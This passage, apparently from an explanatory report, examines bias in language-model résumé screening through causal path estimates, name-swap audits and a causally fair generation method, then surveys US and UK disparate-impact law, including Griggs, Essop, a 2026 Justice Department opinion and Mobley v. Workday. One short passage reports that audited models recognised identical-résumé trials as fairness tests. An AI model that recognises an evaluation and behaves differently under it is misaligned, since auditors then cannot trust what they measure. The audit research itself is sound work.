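| Occupation | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
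| **Sex** | | | | |
| Accountants | 2.3 (2.0) | 2.4 (−0.1) | 1.2 (1.6) | 1.1 (2.0) |
| Construction labourers | −0.3 (−0.4) | 0.2 (0.2) | −1.2 (−0.6) | −2.8 (−1.0) |
| Teachers | 1.0 (0.8) | 1.6 (0.2) | −0.2 (0.4) | −0.3 (0.6) |
| Nurses | 0.5 (−0.5) | −1.6 (−0.4) | 0.2 (−0.4) | 0.6 (−0.2) |
| Software developers | 1.2 (2.8) | −0.2 (1.4) | 0.0 (1.6) | 0.7 (2.7) |
| **Race** | | | | |
| Accountants | 0.7 (2.4) | −4.3 (0.0) | 0.1 (1.2) | 1.2 (1.9) |
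| Construction labourers | 0.8 (0.5) | −0.1 (0.1) | 0.4 (0.3) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Teachers | 0.4 (0.3) | −2.8 (0.3) | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.2) |
| Nurses | 0.1 (0.1) | −3.1 (−0.2) | −0.2 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.0) |
| Software developers | −0.4 (−0.7) | −0.8 (0.3) | −0.5 (0.0) | −0.8 (0.1) |

Most of these effects are small, in some cases because opposing components cancel out. For example, GPT-4o-mini gave male and female software developers almost the same average score. Men gained 1.6 points through qualifications, and women gained about as much through the other paths combined.

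Yu and colleagues also tested four models that read images of résumés, with and without a photo. This brought the number of combinations of model, occupation, format and attribute to 120. In 53 of them, the data showed effects through both qualifications and proxies. In six, a direct and an indirect effect cancelled so closely that the data showed no total effect.

Photos increased the direct effect noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the model InternVL2-8B scored male construction labourers 0.1 points higher than female ones when the résumés had no photos and 7.2 points higher when they did.

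The direct effects are harder to interpret when there is no photo. These résumés reveal sex and race only through the four mediators, so the true direct effect should be zero. Yu and colleagues still detected a direct effect in 49 of 80 such cases. They suggest that models infer sex or race from names and other details and then use that inference, but an effect that depends on a name is indirect, because the name is one of the mediators.

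The estimates probably differ from zero because the analysis sorts first names only into male, female and neutral types, and states into four regions. Any effect of finer differences among names or states is then counted as direct. Few men have typically female names, so the data also allow few comparisons between men and women with the same type of name. For accountants scored by Gemini, the estimates are +5.3 points for the direct effect of sex and −6.2 for the effect through proxies. Their sum, −1.0, is more reliable than either estimate.

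### What a name swap tests

Most audits of language models give the model the same résumé under different names. This tests the path from the protected attribute through the name to the score, while holding education, experience and address fixed. For this one path, a name swap is better evidence than PopResume, because the auditor assigns the names and the result doesn't depend on a causal diagram or on sparse data.

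Like audit studies of employers, swapping the names on résumés misses any effect through qualifications. When Llama scored teachers, men scored 1.0 points higher than women, and 0.8 of that difference came through education and experience. The estimated direct effect and the estimated effect through proxies were each about 0.1 and not distinguishable from zero, so a name swap would probably have found no difference.

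### Name-swap audits of recent models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview. The candidates came in 24,024 pairs, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited candidates with white names 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or sex.

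Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that was not significant after that correction.

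The design of a résumé audit can affect its results as much as the candidates' names do. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any name effect they measured. When all candidates had the same résumé, the models always returned a tie, and when asked, they usually described the task as a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on candidates of varying quality, which made the test harder to recognize.

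Chen and Xiao found that forbidding ties made minority candidates appear to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. The gap disappeared when they allowed ties. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also reports that differences in selection rates depend on the model, the job and whether the model may abstain.

An audit that compares group averages can also miss unequal treatment of individuals. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, varying the candidate's name. The factual sentences stayed largely the same, but the sentence judging the candidate's fit sometimes changed with the name, without consistently favouring any group.

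A résumé can signal sex through its wording as well as its name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave male and female versions of 2,484 résumés different names, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, most of them older, estimated salaries in two recruiter roles. For every model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

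A follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models varied the name line and the descriptions separately. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter, but the male name line did so in only four. If men and women describe themselves differently, wording is a mediator that neither a name swap nor PopResume measures.

### Causally fair generation

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) proposes a way to remove chosen effects from text that a language model writes. In the paper's example, an analyst who needs invented applicants to test an employment service gives the model a person's sex and age and asks for a story that includes education, employment and salary.

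1. A language model lists the variables that the request supplies and those it asks for.
2. The method estimates how these variables are related in survey data.
3. It takes a causal diagram from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove, and the method adjusts the survey data accordingly. It changes variables in causal order and keeps each person's rank among similar people.
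5. The method draws a record from the adjusted data and tells the language model to write a story with exactly those values.

The user lists variables that justify keeping a path, and a path is allowed if it passes through at least one of them. If the list for salary contains only education, sex may affect salary through education, including when education affects employment. The direct path and the path through employment alone are not allowed. The effects of the allowed paths can be calculated without further assumptions if the list also includes every variable that sex influences and that directly affects a listed variable. Otherwise the method relies on the assumption that people would keep their ranks.

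Okanović and colleagues prove that if the user removes all effects of sex, generated records have the same distribution for women and men with the same background characteristics. The method also covers reverse requests, such as supplying the sex of a 40-year-old who earns $52,000. The answer then depends only on background characteristics such as age, not salary. These guarantees require a correct diagram, representative survey data and no hidden common causes among the generated variables.

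Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models on three US surveys and one artificial population. Removing all three kinds of effect reduced the average gap between groups from 6.6 to 0.5 percentage points for the last variable in each causal sequence, and from 8.7 to 0.6 for an earlier one. The four models produced similar results, as expected, since they only write out values drawn elsewhere. The results cover only the facts in the stories, so the wording could still contain stereotypes.

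The test of allowed paths gave less clear results. In the artificial population, with education allowed, removing all other effects cut the gap in low salaries from 9.3 points to 4.2. When the user removed only indirect effects, the path through employment alone should have disappeared, making the indirect effect smaller. Instead, the indirect effect rose from 7.0 points to 7.3 for ordinary requests and fell only to 6.3 for reverse ones.

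The method is not designed to score real applicants. If a user enters an applicant's actual education, that value already reflects any effect of sex on education. Okanović and colleagues suggest replacing it with an adjusted value, which an employer would have to do for every résumé.

### Scores without outcomes

PopResume contains no outcomes to compare with the scores, because its applicants never did the job, so nobody can use it to calculate introduced unfairness or test causal predictive parity. The 2.8 points that male software developers gained through qualifications may match or exaggerate a real difference in job performance. The effect on interviews is also unknown, because it depends on the cut-off an employer chooses.

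*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) comes closer to practice by using résumés from real candidates who had stated their race or sex, and by comparing several language models with a company's own matching software. But past hiring decisions may be biased, and employers can observe job performance only for the people they hired.

Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a known bias. They suggest deliberately adding one to a model along a single path, such as the name, and checking whether it shows up in the estimates. The models they tested are also older than those in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, so the size of the effect through qualifications has yet to be measured in newer models.

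## The law on neutral criteria that disadvantage a group

An employer that screens résumés with a language model may reject one group more often than another even if it gives the model no instruction about race or sex. US employment law has had a test for such cases since 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which concerned an employer's requirement of a high-school diploma and two aptitude tests.

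### Griggs and the diploma requirement

Duke Power ran a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. Since 1955 it had required a diploma for most work outside that department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, took effect on 2 July 1965. That day, the company also began requiring new employees outside the labour department to pass two general aptitude tests.

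In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found in another case that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two tests. The Court linked the differences to the inferior education Black people had received in segregated schools.

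```
Race ----------------------> Schooling
Schooling -----------------> Diploma and test results
Diploma and test results --> Job
Race ----------------------> Job      if the employer considers race
```

The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not adopt the requirements in order to exclude Black workers. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because the requirements kept out a far larger share of Black workers than of white workers and nobody had shown that they predicted performance. White employees hired before the diploma requirement were doing the same jobs well without a diploma.

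### The legal test and the causal diagram

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, describes the three steps of a disparate-impact claim.

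1. The complainant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Disparate treatment corresponds only roughly to the direct arrow from race to the job. The imaginary university that lowered admission rates in the departments women preferred had no direct arrow from sex to admission, but it acted because of sex, and a court could call that disparate treatment. Conversely, an estimated direct effect may come from an unrecorded mediator.

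The first step of an impact claim looks at how much selection rates differ under a practice. This difference is closer to a total variation than to an indirect effect, because the complainant does not have to separate indirect differences from spurious ones. Approving everyone over forty was counterfactually fair in the lending example, but an employer that hired by this rule would probably have to justify it, because the groups differ in age.

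Federal agencies have used a rule of thumb from 1978, the *four-fifths rule*, which treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The test in the earlier hiring example satisfies the rule, because women pass it at 98% of the men's rate. The model trained to predict the test's results fails the rule, because it passes women at only 25% of the men's rate. The biased music test satisfies the rule because women pass it at 90% of the men's rate, even though every talented person it fails is a woman.

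Courts can examine one practice at a time, much as an analyst examines one path. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the higher overall promotion rate for Black candidates did not excuse the test.

The business necessity defence requires a criterion to be related to job performance. Such a criterion plays a role like that of a resolving variable in the Berkeley case. But the 1978 guidelines accept evidence that a criterion correlates with performance, and a correlation can come from a common cause, as it does between the music school's two tests. The defence also covers the criterion as a whole and, unlike causal predictive parity, does not require its effect on hiring to match its effect on performance.

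The third step compares the employer's practice with a less discriminatory alternative, which may use different mediators or predict a different outcome, so no single arrow in the causal diagram represents the alternative. The health-cost system shows why such comparisons are difficult, although Title VII does not cover patient care. The model that predicted chronic conditions captured more illness but less cost than the model that predicted costs, so whether it was equally effective depends on what the hospital wanted to find.

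### Essop and an unexplained gap

*Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a general test, the Core Skills Assessment, that staff at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, had to pass before promotion to certain grades. A 2010 report found that ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate. Nobody knew why the groups' results differed, whereas in *Griggs* the Court could point to segregated schools.

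Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits a provision, criterion or practice that puts a group, and the individual complainant, at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In a case about an employer's test, the Court of Appeal decided that the claimants had to show why the test disadvantaged their group. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the claimants had to show that the test disadvantaged the group but did not have to explain why.

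The claimants did not need to identify the arrows between ethnicity and the test result in the diagram, but they did need a causal link between the requirement and their own disadvantage. A candidate who failed because they did not turn up or did not finish the paper would have no claim if the requirement itself was not the reason.

The Court also decided the case of Naeem, a Muslim chaplain in the prison service, which based pay on length of service. The prison service had no salaried Muslim chaplains before 2002, so they had less service on average than Christian chaplains. The Court accepted that the pay scale put Muslim chaplains at a disadvantage, even though nothing about their religion made long service harder. Naeem still lost, because an employment tribunal had found the scale justified during the transition to a shorter one.

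Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral criterion is indirectly discriminatory if it would put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The Essop rule suits complaints about language models, because a claimant could compare selection rates without knowing which words in a résumé changed the score. The claimant would still need those rates, which the employer or its software supplier usually holds.

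### The Justice Department opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on legal questions, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had asked for the opinion. Its main target is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 rules that contain the four-fifths rule.

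| Question | The 1978 guidelines | The Office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does intent matter? | No | Yes; impact serves as evidence of likely intentional discrimination |
| How can an employer justify a practice? | Mainly through a detailed validation study | By showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose |
| Who must find the cause of a disparity? | The employer examines the parts of its hiring process | The complainant proves that the challenged practice caused it |
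| Who looks for an alternative? | The employer, as part of validation | The complainant, who must prove that it works equally well |

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost an impact claim. The Office concludes that the Constitution bars the government from pressuring employers this way, and that Title VII is constitutional only if courts limit impact claims to practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination.

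The Office sets a low standard for business necessity. A practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful", and the Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are job-related. Duke Power lost in court for using aptitude tests and a high-school graduation requirement.

The Office reconciles its view with Griggs by arguing that the company's segregated jobs, and its introduction of the tests on the day Title VII took effect, created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That argument could justify the result, but it fits less well with the Court's reasoning. The Court accepted the finding that there was no discriminatory intent and held that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

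A weak predictor might pass the Office's test. The earlier hiring model is right only 51% of the time, yet it turns a 1.2-point gap between men and women into a 60-point gap. Passing each applicant at random, with a chance equal to their predicted probability, would avoid this. But that method would be right 50% of the time, so the employer could reject it as less effective.

### A disparity inherited from schooling

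The Office also requires complainants to prove that the practice itself, "not external factors or other employer practices", caused the disparity. This requirement matters most when the disparity began before anyone applied for the job.

Suppose an employer receives applications from 100 white and 100 Black people, of whom 34 and 12 have diplomas. It hires half of those with diplomas, so 17 white and 6 Black applicants get jobs. The gap in hiring rates is

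(0.34 − 0.12) × 0.5 = 0.11

The first factor comes from schooling and the second from the employer's rule. If the employer filled the same 23 jobs without regard to diplomas, each group would get 11 or 12 on average. The gap would also disappear if schooling had been equal. The 11 points can't be divided between the two factors, because the gap requires both.

The causation requirement has two possible meanings. Under a narrow reading, the complainant must identify the rule that turns the difference in diplomas into a difference in hiring. The diploma rule does this, so the claim passes the first step. Under a broad reading, schooling is an external factor, and an employer is not responsible for a difference that schools created. The claim then fails at the first step, as would the claim in Griggs. The same reasoning would defeat most claims about indirect effects, since the mediators that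 a model uses usually reflect conditions outside the employer's control.

The narrow reading fits the statute better. The test under Title VII is whether a practice causes a disparate impact, and the impact in this example is the loss of jobs, not the lack of diplomas. The Office of Legal Counsel also relies on *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), in which cannery workers compared the racial make-up of two kinds of job. The Supreme Court required them to identify the hiring practices responsible for the difference, and a complaint about a diploma rule already identifies the practice.

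But parts of the opinion point towards the broad reading. It quotes the Supreme Court's concern that businesses should not face lawsuits over "racial disparities they did not create". It also criticizes EEOC rules on affirmative action for encouraging employers to consider the effects of discrimination by other institutions, and says this ignores the causation requirement. Segregated schools are a clear example of such institutions.

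Even the broad reading allows a claim about introduced unfairness. In the hiring example, an employer could blame earlier schooling for the 1.2-point gap in test results, but not for the other 58.8 points in the model's predictions. The complainant would need both the test results and the predictions to prove this, and would still have to overcome the low standard for business necessity.

British law contradicts the broad reading. In Essop, the Court accepted that the reasons for a group's disadvantage may lie outside the employer's control. An employer therefore cannot defeat a claim by showing that the disadvantage began at school, though it can still defend its criterion as justified.

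### Opposition and later changes

Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends the older understanding of the law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and she warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. Under the Office's presumption, a complainant might have to prove that such a system is not job-related.

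The history of the statute also supports Burrows's side. Under Wards Cove, complainants had to disprove a business justification. In 1991, Congress required employers to prove the justification instead, and wrote the impact test into Title VII. If impact were only evidence of intent, it is hard to see why Congress would have added a separate test to a law that already banned intentional discrimination. The Office answers that a stricter test would be unconstitutional, which is a question for the courts.

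The opinion does not bind courts, and employers can still lose disparate impact claims, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. The law firm expects employers to use the Office's arguments in future cases. A 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, objected to the agency's change, citing the growing use of AI tools that can be biased.

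The EEOC has since withdrawn some of its older rules and guidance. On 28 October 2026, it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect. The guidance had warned employers that an arrest does not prove someone committed a crime, a distinction that also matters for the Broward County risk scores. The agency did not tell employers to abandon lawful practices they had adopted because of the guidance.

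The EEOC then moved to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent a proposal to the White House for review. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the agency voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind them, leaving liability under Title VII unchanged. TrustList is a British listings website, so its account of the vote needs confirmation from the agency or an established outlet.

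Another vote that day is better documented. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC ended the requirement that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. Lucas argued that companies had misused the data to make decisions by race or sex, and that investigators can still demand it when necessary. Kotagal replied that discrimination would become harder to prove. Because the companies' reports left out rejected applicants, they could not establish the impact of a particular hiring model, but they helped investigators decide where to look.

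States can apply their own laws regardless of what federal agencies do. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring and other employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect. The state also bars them from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, cover disparate impact and treat an employer's efforts to test for bias as relevant evidence.

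### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, applies the impact test to software that many employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued the supplier, Workday, in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its system without success. In July 2024, the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday may have acted as an agent of the employers.

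In May 2025, the judge allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. People aged forty or over could join if Workday's system had denied them a recommendation since September 2020. In this preliminary ruling, the judge found that the applicants had enough in common to proceed together, but did not decide whether Workday's tools had disadvantaged them.

To prove that, the applicants must connect a specific feature of the software, such as its ranking or a cut-off, with a lower success rate for older people. As with the Berkeley departments, pooling all applications could give a misleading answer, and so could comparing applicants within each position.

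Age can affect a score through graduation dates, years of experience, career breaks or listed skills. The applicants do not have to measure each path to show an impact, but the paths matter for the defence. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can rely on a reasonable factor other than age, which is generally easier to establish than business necessity. Workday could more easily defend an effect that comes from relevant recent training than one that comes from graduation dates. Changing only the graduation date on otherwise identical résumés would test whether the date itself affects the score, but would miss age differences in experience and training.

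The June 2026 opinion expressly leaves age claims aside, so it gives Workday little direct help against the collective action. It is more relevant to Mobley's race claim under Title VII. The age claim faces a different obstacle, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that employees, but not job applicants, can bring impact claims under the age law. Those decisions do not bind the California court.

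### Credit

A lender's use of savings or debt raises similar questions under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act's regulations have long recognized an *effects test*, under which a neutral lending criterion can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient justification. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes those regulations, proposed removing the test and stating that the Act does not cover disparate impact.

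Under that proposal, the estimated 6.1 points of the New York mortgage gap that passed through applicants' finances would not support a claim under the credit law unless a lender had used finances to disguise discrimination by race. Mortgage applicants can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact. That Act does not apply to car loans or ordinary credit cards.
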